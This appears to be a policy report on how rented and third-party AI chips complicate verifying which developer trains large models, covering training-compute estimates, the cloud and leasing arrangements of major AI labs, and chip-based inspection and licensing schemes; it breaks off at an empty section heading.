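# How rented and third-party chips make it hard to verify who trains large AI models

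## Background: the chain from the chip to the developer

Verifying AI training means establishing, from outside a company, who trains large AI models and on what scale. Governments want to know because some laws attach duties to models above a certain size, and because the United States tries to keep its most advanced chips from certain users. Most proposals start with the chips, since hardware is easier to find and count than software. But the company that trains a model often rents its chips, and a list of chips and their owners then identifies only the company that rents them out.

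### Large training runs, and why regulators look to chips

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. To train it, a program works through a vast collection of text or other data and adjusts the weights a little at each step. For a large model, this takes thousands of accelerators, or AI chips (processors for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), with links fast enough to let them work as one machine. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B and that state-of-the-art training runs usually last two to four months.

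A training run is usually measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Counts are written in powers of ten, so 1e25 means a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Two common legal thresholds are 1e25 FLOP, used in the EU's AI Act, and 1e26 FLOP, from a 2023 US executive order. The largest runs exceed both. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and hardware, estimates that the largest run it knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP. It also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

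*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons to focus on chips rather than data or algorithms. Large-scale training is detectable, because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of power. Chips are excludable, because a supplier can withhold a physical object, while restricting access to data, algorithms or finished models is much harder. Computing power is quantifiable. Finally, a small number of firms dominate key steps in the supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei make up the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. Cost also limits who can build large data centres. The largest on Epoch AI's list, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs.

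Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, and Erben and colleagues concede that the link between compute and ability has weakened as developers get more of their gains after the main training phase. They still consider training compute the best measure available before a model is in use, partly because a third party such as a compute provider could check it without seeing the developer's secrets.

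### The parties and their records

Up to six parties may stand between an accelerator and the model trained on it. The table lists the records each would normally hold.

| Party | What it does | Records it normally holds |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Holds title to the accelerators | Purchase papers, serial numbers, leases, loan agreements |
| Data-centre operator | Runs the building, its power and its cooling | Location, power readings, logs of who enters and what moves in or out |
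| Compute provider | Lets others use accelerators that it owns or operates | Customer's name and payment details, bills, hours of use, network traffic |
| Reseller | Buys capacity from a provider and sells it on | Its own customer's contract and bills |
| Customer | Signs the contract with the provider | The contract, account log-ins, often the job logs (which program ran on which machines, and when) |
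| Developer | Decides on the training run and controls the resulting model | Code, training data, job logs, model weights |

A chain of six separate firms would be unusual. Google designs and owns its TPUs and trains models on them through its division Google DeepMind, so one corporate group fills nearly every row. Other chains are longer than they look. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some capacity from "neoclouds", newer cloud companies focused on AI, and rents it out again to its own customers. Some hardware that Epoch attributes to a technology company may be co-owned by a data-centre developer or outside investors, through a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle (a company that exists only to hold a particular asset). The chipmaker's sales records may not show the eventual owner either, since the immediate buyer can be a firm that assembles servers.

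The compute provider matters most here, because it deals with both the machines and a paying customer. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used interviews and the privacy policies of large and small providers to establish what data providers collect. Providers already keep customer details, billing data (which hardware, for how many hours) and cluster-wide readings such as power consumption and traffic between machines. Some also record how hard each chip is working. By design, they normally cannot inspect the customer's code, data or training settings.

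These records are better evidence of how much computing a provider sold than of who bought it. Heim and colleagues found that customers can potentially fake much of the identifying information but would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing data on hardware and hours.

When the provider and developer are the same firm, identifying the developer is mostly no longer a problem, but that firm holds all the records and has a stake in what they show. Heim and colleagues have a similar concern about close partnerships between a provider and a developer, because both gain from fast progress and have reason to collude on false reports. They want extra outside scrutiny in such cases.

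### Forms of rental

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the general name for renting raw computing capacity on which the customer runs its own software. It covers several quite different arrangements, which leave different traces.

With on-demand instances, a customer opens an account, starts a machine and pays for the time it runs. Heim and colleagues report billing intervals of seconds to hours. The provider's own software usually runs beneath the customer's and divides the hardware among users, which gives the provider a view of each machine. On-demand instances suit small jobs. A large training run needs thousands of closely linked chips at once for weeks, and few customers would count on that many being available.

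A reserved cluster is a fixed block of linked machines that the provider sets aside for one customer for days, months or, under large contracts, years. The contract specifies the number of chips and the length of use, which a regulator would like to know, but includes less detail about individual jobs. Customers of this size often run their own scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, so the job logs stay with them.

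Some developers rent a whole building, as at the New Carlisle site, where the tenant is publicly known. Outsiders still don't know how the tenant divides the building between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). If a tenant is itself a compute provider, investigators who know its name still have to identify its customers.

Finally, a provider can hand over anything from a few servers to an entire cluster without any of its own software on the machines, an arrangement known as bare metal. The provider then loses the readings that depend on privileged software inside the machine, such as counts of the instructions each chip has carried out. According to Heim and colleagues, it can still measure the power each machine draws and the traffic between machines. Power is only a rough measure of the work done, because a busy chip draws far more than an idle one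 but consumption does not rise in simple proportion to the work.

### How much computing a rented cluster can do

Training compute follows from four quantities:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds}$$

Peak speed is the maximum speed listed on the chip's datasheet, in FLOP per second. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that a run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

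Take 10,000 H100s. Each has a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, the common format for training. At 40% utilisation the cluster performs about 3.96e18 operations per second. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, and the product is about 3.1e25 FLOP, three times the lower legal threshold and under a third of the higher one. The cluster passes 1e25 after 29 days. It needs about 293 days to reach 1e26, much longer than developers usually train, so a developer with that target would rent more chips: roughly 32,500 H100s would get there in 90 days. (Heim and colleagues give a higher figure, around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. By the formula, that fleet would reach about 1.6e26.)

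Utilisation is the least certain part of this calculation. The conventional assumption is 40%; *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses it to estimate the clusters behind the largest known runs, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s. But Erben and colleagues give a normal range of 20% to 60%, and utilisation is not always higher on newer hardware. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts steady-state utilisation in the main training phase at 21% on Nvidia's B300 chips, and at 18% once it counts the warm-up after restarts. At 20% to 60% utilisation, the 10,000 H100s would perform between 1.5e25 and 4.6e25 FLOP over 90 days. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips and the exact dates would still be unsure of the total by a factor of three. The Commission, by comparison, expects developers to estimate their own training compute to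 within 30%.

The number format adds more uncertainty. Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever the format. Suppose a regulator sees only the bill and calculates an upper limit by assuming 100% utilisation, which is impossible in practice. In the example, the regulator could rule out that the customer reached 1e26 FLOP if the training used 16-bit arithmetic, because the limit would be 7.7e25, but not if it used 8-bit arithmetic, which raises the limit to about 1.5e26.

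A second method calculates the number from the model itself, by multiplying six by the number of weights active at each step and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For Llama 3.1 405B this gives 3.8e25 FLOP. This method is often more convenient for a developer but much less useful to anyone else, since developers tend to keep a model's design and the size of its training data secret. The hardware formula needs mostly records that a provider also holds, which is partly why Erben and colleagues recommend it to regulators.

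For a rental contract, the formula gives only a "compute budget", the term Heim and colleagues use for the computing that a customer could do with its chips in the time it has them. The customer may use the whole budget to train one large model, split it among several small ones, or use it to serve an existing model.

### Four questions about a chip

Talk of "tracking AI chips" tends to run together four questions that call for different evidence.

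- Where are the chips? This is a physical fact, and an inspector or a power meter can help to settle it.
- Who owns them? The answer lies in purchase papers and company registers, and it need not match the location. US cloud companies commonly build data centres abroad.
- What are they computing? Measurements of the machines give a partial answer. They can support a guess that a cluster is training a model. They do not separate the operations that count in law from those that do not: the European Commission, for instance, leaves out failed experiments whose only product is a lesson for the researchers.
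- For whom are they computing? That means the developer, who may be neither the owner, nor the operator, nor the name on the contract.

Epoch AI has separate data on who owns AI chips, where they are and who uses them. Its ownership figures attribute rented chips to the cloud company and do not show which country the chips are in. A separate database of large data centres gives locations, but only for a minority of the world's stock. Epoch AI added estimates of who uses the chips only in September 2026, with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and these are much rougher. The estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. The estimates also do not separate training from research and inference.

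Heim and Egan (2023) argued in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US export-control agency, that renting out chips gives governments more control than selling them. Once an exporter has sold a chip, there is little oversight of who receives it next and none of what it computes. A rented chip stays with a provider that meters its use and can cut the customer off at any time. This advantage is real but depends on identity checks. Heim and Egan say that providers can restrict access by country "provided sufficient end user checks". Because users can reach a rented chip over a network, its location doesn't determine which country's developers benefit from it.

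The difficulty is in establishing who a chip is being used for. Its location, ownership and activity all leave some trace in or around the machine, but its link to the developer depends on who gives the instructions and who ends up with the weights, which are matters of contracts and control. The chip is no different when the customer is acting for someone else. The size of a training run no longer identifies the developer either. On the assumptions above, a run of 1e26 FLOP in 90 days would use less than 5% of a site like New Carlisle, which has 700,000 H100 equivalents, and in a building with many tenants it could belong to any of the larger ones.

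Whether the formula gives the right total also depends on this question. Suppose four customers under different names each rent 10,000 H100s for 90 days, one after another, each from a different provider, and each passes the half-trained model on to the next. Each contract comes to about 3.1e25 FLOP. Every provider could correctly report the location, the owner and even the type of work, and none would record a run above 1e26 FLOP. The model would have taken 1.2e26 FLOP, but only someone who knew that all four customers were acting for the same developer could work that out. Heim and colleagues warn of this kind of evasion, in which a developer trains a model in stages across several accounts or companies.

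## Leading AI companies that train on other companies' chips

Cloud partners own virtually all of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The two developers are among the world's largest users of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts their combined share of working AI computing power at 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. A register of chip owners would list Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google instead of the two developers.

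### OpenAI

Microsoft was OpenAI's first large provider. The table shows OpenAI's biggest cloud contracts. The amounts come from Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker*, except Oracle's, which comes from a tally by the investor Tunguz.

| Provider and presumed chip owner | Chips | Size of the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Mostly Nvidia | At least $250 billion |
| Oracle | Nvidia, including the GB200 | 4.5 gigawatts, about $300 billion |
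| Amazon | Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | $38 billion over seven years from 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Nvidia | $22.4 billion |

The owners are "presumed" because Microsoft, for example, also supplies customers with capacity that it rents from neoclouds. An OpenAI job on Microsoft's cloud could therefore run on chips whose owner has no contract with OpenAI.

OpenAI kept adding capacity in 2026. In January it committed to buying $10 billion of computing from the chipmaker Cerebras, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Data Center Frontier's *OpenAI and the Rise of the Multi-Cloud AI Factory* (2026) describes larger deals with Amazon and Microsoft by March. At the end of April OpenAI announced that it had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States, a goal it had set for 2029, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). OpenAI said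 it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so most of the contracted capacity was probably not yet running.

OpenAI also has deals for the chips themselves. Tom's Hardware lists a deal for 6 gigawatts of AMD processors, with deliveries starting in the second half of 2026, and a term sheet with Broadcom for 10 gigawatts of accelerators that OpenAI designs. OpenAI may not own even the chips it designs, since a cloud partner or a finance company could buy the machines and rent them to it.

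The name "Stargate" does little to identify who owns the hardware. It began in January 2025 as a $500 billion venture among OpenAI, Oracle and the investor SoftBank, but Bloomberg now calls it a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data-centre plans. *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute* describes the original arrangement, in which Oracle would provide the hardware, SoftBank would secure the money and OpenAI would receive the computing. Oracle reportedly planned to buy about 400,000 GB200 chips for $40 billion for the site that the builder Crusoe is developing at Abilene, Texas (Coinlive, *OpenAI Signs $30 Billion Annual Deal With Oracle*). On those figures, a register of chip owners would attribute computing equal to about a million H100s to Oracle and would not include OpenAI.

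Nvidia also sees who uses its chips only indirectly. In its annual report, it said that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

### Anthropic

More is public about Anthropic's contracts because the company published a prospectus for a stock-market listing in October 2026. The table follows the summary in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware). Trainium is Amazon's own AI chip.

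| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, on equipment leases | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases, some from 2026 and more from 2027 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
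| Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 |
| AMD | AMD MI450 | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 |

The minimum Anthropic owes Google has since risen to $121.3 billion in an amended filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). By 10 November, Anthropic had disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, much of it payable as late as 2045, according to *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (Observer, 2026).

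These disclosures are unusually detailed, but they are written for investors and focus on money. Anthropic gives no figures in gigawatts and no breakdown by type of chip. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft the minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, so payment records would show how much capacity it had reserved but not how much it had used. Securities filings also leave out some deals. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found a contract with CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a CoreWeave press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the US securities regulator.

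In most of these contracts, the cloud company or its financiers presumably own the chips, but the leased TPUs belong to a separate company. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes this company as a special-purpose vehicle with roughly $36 billion of debt, which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were placing with lenders. It buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for sites reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Cape Fear Advisors had to piece together the vehicle's debts from the filings of four other companies. In October 2026, a group of banks and Blackstone agreed to a $63 billion deal to finance another new company, which will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

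A register of owners would list these finance companies, which would not help an official looking for an AI developer. If the register also recorded lessees, it would name Anthropic. Tracing the developer takes fewer steps under an equipment lease than under a cloud contract, because the lessor must know which machines it has leased and to whom, while a cloud customer may buy only an amount of capacity.

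Leases of this kind are likely to become more common. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners secure the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing from them. Anthropic presents this as a way to depend less on Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but it would still not own the buildings or most of the machines.

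### One site from the land to the tenants

Colossus II, in Memphis, Tennessee, shows that one building can be linked to several companies. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, developed the site and is now part of Musk's SpaceX.

County property records identify who owns the land, but the landowner may have no stake in the machines on it. The financing is harder to trace. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that outside parties share ownership of the computing at some of xAI's data centres, but does not specify which. If a special-purpose vehicle holds title to chips at Colossus II, the register should list that vehicle. Otherwise it should list SpaceX, which runs the site and, according to Forlini, owns the Nvidia chips it rents to Anthropic.

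At least two developers use Colossus II. In its May 2026 prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX disclosed that it was training Grok 5 there and had agreements to give Anthropic capacity across Colossus II and the older Colossus site for $1.25 billion a month. An official who assumed that the chip owner was the developer would be right about Grok 5 but wrong about anything Anthropic trained in the same building. The register of chip owners would list SpaceX and perhaps a finance company, so to find Anthropic, the official would need SpaceX's record of which machines it had assigned to whom, and when.

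The older site is a simpler case, but the register would be less useful there. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation and with 16-bit arithmetic, Anthropic could reach 1e26 FLOP there in about ten days, but the register would suggest xAI as the only developer at that address.

The tenant can also change quickly. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic can cancel its SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Ninety days is about the length of one large training run, so officials who update a list of tenants once a year could miss a developer altogether.

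### Developers with their own chips

Google, the main exception, holds around 25% of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Google DeepMind trains its models on these chips in Google's buildings, so the chips' registered owner is also the company training the models.

No outside provider holds a second set of records for Google's training. A regulator can compare OpenAI's declaration about training at an Oracle site with Oracle's bills, but when DeepMind trains a model, the declaration and the usage logs both come from Google. The remaining outside evidence is about supply. Broadcom's revenue from TPUs gives a rough idea of how many Google has received, and a power company knows how much electricity a site draws. Neither shows how Google divided its machines. Google says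 about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud division, but Epoch AI points out that this includes Google's own Gemini services for businesses as well as outside customers such as Anthropic.

Renting chips does not guarantee independent records, because providers can be close partners of the AI companies they serve, as Heim and colleagues warn. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and they also sell it computing, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs, Forlini reports. This is some evidence that a provider's records are informative.

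Meta and xAI have both owned and rented chips. Meta owned roughly 10% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but from late that year it also signed large deals to rent capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. It will share ownership of Hyperion, its planned giant data centre, with outside parties. xAI rented from Oracle until at least 2024, and SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. For companies like these, the register would be right about some training runs and miss others, and nobody could tell which from the register alone.

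### How the world's chips are divided

The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, which calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch measures computing power in H100 equivalents, which weight each chip by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

Much of this is inferred from revenue. Nvidia has disclosed that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre sales, but not how much each buys. Epoch AI divides that half among them using financial analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. For Oracle before 2025, it had little more than one research firm's figure for 2024. It leaves smuggled chips out of its estimate for China. It also counts all TPUs as Google's, but plans to revisit that choice now that Broadcom is selling them for Anthropic's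 use.

For users, Epoch AI gives these rougher estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Median | 90% interval | Main chip owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
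| xAI (SpaceX) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The interval for xAI is by far the narrowest because, at the time, it ran most of its work in two data centres of its own, which outsiders could study directly. Google and Meta also own most of the computing capacity they use, but their intervals are wider because outsiders cannot see how they divide it.

Nobody outside the industry can give a firm figure for how much of the world's AI chip capacity is rented out. The 15% to 20% that OpenAI and Anthropic used is a minimum, since it leaves out every other cloud customer. The large cloud companies divide their chips among rental to customers, their own AI laboratories and their own products, and Epoch AI calls the relative size of these three uses "quite unclear".

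### What public data reveal about a training run

Outsiders can estimate the size of a developer's fleet reasonably well if the developer publishes some information to start from. For OpenAI, Epoch AI converted the disclosed 1.9 gigawatts into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's providers bought the same mix as Nvidia's customers in general. It also divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion by the hourly price of renting a chip. The two methods gave similar results, 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100 equivalents.

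Anthropic had published no such figure. The estimate for its fleet starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that growth late in the year or cheaper chips could explain the gap. As a check, it counted chips at Amazon's Indiana campus, which is widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, and found about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. This supports the view that Anthropic's fleet was large but does not establish its size.

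An estimate of a company's total chips gives only a very loose upper limit on the compute used in any single training run. By the formula for training compute, with 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed about 5.4e27 FLOP in 90 days, more than ten times the estimate for the largest known run. Public data can therefore establish that OpenAI had enough chips to exceed 1e26 FLOP many times over, but not that any of its training runs exceeded that threshold.

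Data on spending narrow this only a little. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* argues that most of a research budget goes on experiments and other preparatory work, and only a minority on the final run that produces a named model. It draws on evidence that emerged when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares. But these figures are averages over months or years, and a company can put far more of its machines on one run for a few weeks.

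The public record almost never links a particular model to particular machines. SpaceX's sentence about Grok 5 is a rare exception, but it omits the dates and the number of chips. Anthropic treats its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and has built software that assigns work to different chips at different cloud companies. An outsider who had read all of its contracts would still not know which provider hosted a given run, or whether Anthropic had split the run among several.

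## Monitoring built into chips, when the chip's owner is not the developer

One way to link a model to the machines that trained it is to have the chips record what they train. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes such a scheme (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model). The scheme is meant to give governments high confidence that nobody is using large numbers of specialised chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. For example, a rule might forbid training a model with more than 1e26 FLOP without safety tests. Developers could keep their models, data and settings secret, and the scheme would not affect consumer devices.

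### Shavit's scheme

The scheme has four steps.

1. A chip's firmware (the basic software built into it) occasionally takes a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory and logs a fingerprint of them.
2. An inspector picks chips at random from a register and reads their logs.
3. For each fingerprint, the party under inspection supplies a training transcript: the training data, the settings, and copies of the weights saved at intervals during the run.
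4. The inspector checks that training according to the transcript really does lead to the fingerprinted weights, and that the rules allowed the run.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can recalculate the hash, but nobody can recover the weights from it, so the log doesn't reveal the model. In a large training run, each chip holds only part of the model, so its fingerprint covers only that part.

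Step 4 is the hardest. Repeating a whole run that used 10,000 chips for three months would be far too expensive. Shavit therefore builds on "proof of learning", a technique in which the inspector repeats only short stretches of training between saved copies of the weights. This retraining would take place on machines that both sides trust. The results seldom match exactly, because different machines round numbers slightly differently, so the inspector has to decide how large a difference to accept. A dishonest developer might also invent a transcript afterwards to fit the fingerprint. To make this harder, developers can hand over hashes of their transcripts in advance, which commits them to the contents. Shavit presents all this as technical problems still to solve, including the development of a new variant of proof of learning.

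The scheme also needs a nearly complete register of chips, since a developer could otherwise train on ones that no inspector knows about. Shavit proposes monitoring the supply chain and keeping a directory of chip owners.

Shavit calls the inspector the "Verifier" and the inspected party the "Prover", and assumes that the Prover both owns the chips and trains the model. He mentions cloud computing only briefly and gives no separate procedure for customers who train on someone else's chips. The assumption fits Google DeepMind but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips. It is also less of a problem when the Prover is a whole country, a case Shavit also has in mind, because a government can order both its cloud companies and its developers to cooperate. But if a foreign developer rents the chips, that government may be unable to obtain the transcript.

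### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a training run used a share *f* of all the chips on the register, and the inspector checks *s* chips at random. The chance of picking at least one chip from the run is

$$1 - (1 - f)^s$$

The term in brackets is the chance that a single pick misses the run, and the inspector fails only if every pick misses. At *f* = 1%, about 300 picks give a 95% chance of finding the run.

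| Share of chips used in the run | Inspections for a 95% chance | Inspections for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,301 |

The last row approximates one large run among all the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic imply a world total of roughly 15 to 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. A run of 1e26 FLOP in 90 days needs about 32,500 H100s, or around 0.2% of that total. Fifteen hundred inspections are probably manageable, even if each involves a visit.

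The formula holds only if every chip in the run carries a fingerprint. Suppose instead that the firmware logs at random moments, on average once every 30 days. A 90-day run then has a 95% chance of leaving a fingerprint on any given chip, compared with 28% for a ten-day run. Short runs are still no safer for someone breaking the rules, because finishing in ten days takes nine times as many chips. About 83,000 of them would carry a fingerprint, compared with 31,000 in the slower run.

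A developer also gains little by spreading the run over several providers if one inspector samples from all the providers' chips together, because *f* stays the same. But if each provider has a different inspector, each inspector may find only part of the run.

### What a hit reveals about a rented chip

If an inspector finds a fingerprint of a model's weights on a chip whose owner trains its own models, the inspector knows to ask the owner for the training transcript. An owner that cannot explain the fingerprint is under suspicion. But a compute provider that owns the chip can truthfully answer that the weights belonged to a customer and that it never saw the training data.

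The inspector must then work out which customer had the chip when the firmware took the snapshot. If three customers used a chip in turn between January and September, an inspector who reads its log in October may find fingerprints from all three. To match each fingerprint to a customer, the inspector needs the provider's record of who had which chip on which day, and a time stamp that no customer could alter. The fingerprints also have to survive each change of customer, although providers have good reason to wipe a machine before the next customer gets it.

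Fingerprints are also harder to account for in a rented fleet. If a run used 1% of the chips, an inspector who checks 299 should expect to find about three that were part of it. The other 296 may carry fingerprints too, because firmware that copies whatever weights are in memory will also log small experiments and finished models that serve users. The inspector can't tell which three matter until someone explains the other fingerprints. Google could do that for its own work from one set of files, but a cloud company might have to ask dozens of customers, many of whom were running downloaded models for which they had no transcript. The inspector could keep copies of popular published models to recognise them, but customers often adapt such models, and an adapted version has a different hash.

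Shavit's scheme has one large advantage over billing records. When a developer trains a model in four stages under four names, each bill looks like a separate, smaller run. But the second customer's transcript would have to start from weights that were already partly trained. The inspector could ask where those weights came from, trace the model back to the first customer, and add up the stages. This works only if every earlier customer still exists and has kept its files. Otherwise the inspector knows that earlier training took place, but not how much or for whom.

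Even a complete transcript of a training run may not identify the developer. A front company could hand over all the right files even though another party decided on the training and received the weights.

### Tying the log to a customer

One remedy is to record the customer's identity in the log. At the start of a rental, the provider would load a digital certificate for that customer onto each chip. The firmware would sign the certificate together with the fingerprint and the time, so the provider could not later attribute the run to someone else. For privacy, the certificate could carry a number instead of a name, and the provider would reveal the name on a lawful request. On bare-metal rentals, the provider would have to load the certificate before handing over the machines and prevent the tenant from replacing it.

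A cheaper version requires no changes to the chips. The provider keeps a list of which customer had which chips, and every day sends the regulator a hash of that list. The hash doesn't reveal the list, but the regulator can use it later to check that the provider hasn't rewritten the list. In either version, the identity in the log is only as reliable as the provider's check on the customer. If the customer is a reseller, the certificate names the reseller, which would need to issue further certificates to its own customers.

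The customer would have to agree by contract to keep a training transcript. A provider could make this a condition of any large rental and require the customer to submit hashes of the transcript during the run. The provider could check that the hashes arrived, but not whether the transcript was genuine. Developers would be reluctant to let providers try to verify the transcript, since some providers compete with them. A regulator, or machines that both sides trust, would have to verify it instead.

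A contract is also of little use against a customer that has closed down, so the provider could hold an encrypted copy of the training data and the weights saved during training. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, one set of weights takes about 0.81 terabytes in 16-bit numbers, so a hundred sets take 81 terabytes. The training text, some 15.6 trillion tokens, adds about 62 terabytes at four bytes per token. The extra data needed to resume training from each saved point could bring the total to several hundred terabytes. Storing all this would cost little compared with renting thousands of accelerators. But somebody other than the customer must also hold the key, or the copy becomes useless when the customer disappears.

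How long these records must be kept depends on how often inspectors visit. If they visit a site once a year, a fingerprint can be almost a year old when they first read it, and the training run may have started four months before the snapshot. Transcripts would have to be kept for at least 16 months, plus the time it takes to find the customer and, if that customer is a reseller, the reseller's customer. Two years seems a reasonable minimum. Fingerprints take up little storage, since a hash can be as short as 32 bytes. Customer lists need to be kept just as long, because without them nobody can match a fingerprint to a tenant.

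### Licences, limits and guarantees

Inspection in Shavit's scheme comes after training. Some later designs would have the chip itself prevent a forbidden training run. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described two such designs in 2024.

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid licence, a digitally signed file that permits a certain amount of use. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its operator installs a new one. The issuer, which could be the chipmaker or a government agency, can ask who the user is before the work begins. But the applicant would normally be the chip's owner. A provider with a licence for 10,000 chips can serve any number of tenants on them, and the licence does not restrict who they are. Separate licences for each customer would help, but they would cause a delay every time a tenant changed. The issuer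 would also still have to discover whether several customers were acting for one developer.

The other design, called the "fixed set", lets a chip exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, so nobody can join thousands of them into one efficient training cluster. This is the only kind of control that does not depend on knowing who the developer is, because the limit applies to every tenant equally. But it would also prevent permitted developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic from training large models on these chips, and if the authorities exempted some clusters, they would again have to find out who was renting them.

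James Petrie and colleagues have proposed a more ambitious approach, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A second, secure processor would sit beside the accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would monitor the accelerator's work and enforce rules that the parties had agreed on and could later update. It could also issue signed statements, for example that a run stayed below a certain number of operations, without revealing the code or data. In a rented data centre, the developer would not have to trust the provider with its secrets, and the regulator would not have to rely on the provider's honesty.

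Such a processor might attach a running total of training compute to the weights, which would stay with the model as it moved between providers. If a model used 3.1e25 FLOP at each of four providers, the final total would be about 1.2e26, regardless of who signed the contracts. The total would account for all the stages of training but would not establish who the developer was. This approach would also require new hardware and an agreement on which chips' signatures to accept.

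Chipmakers dislike outside control over chips they have sold. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This objection applies most directly to licences that can shut a chip down. Logging fingerprints would not stop a chip from running, but it would also require firmware that the owner cannot alter. Cloud companies would also have reason to object to licences, because one that expired could halt a customer's job halfway through.

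### How to check where a chip is

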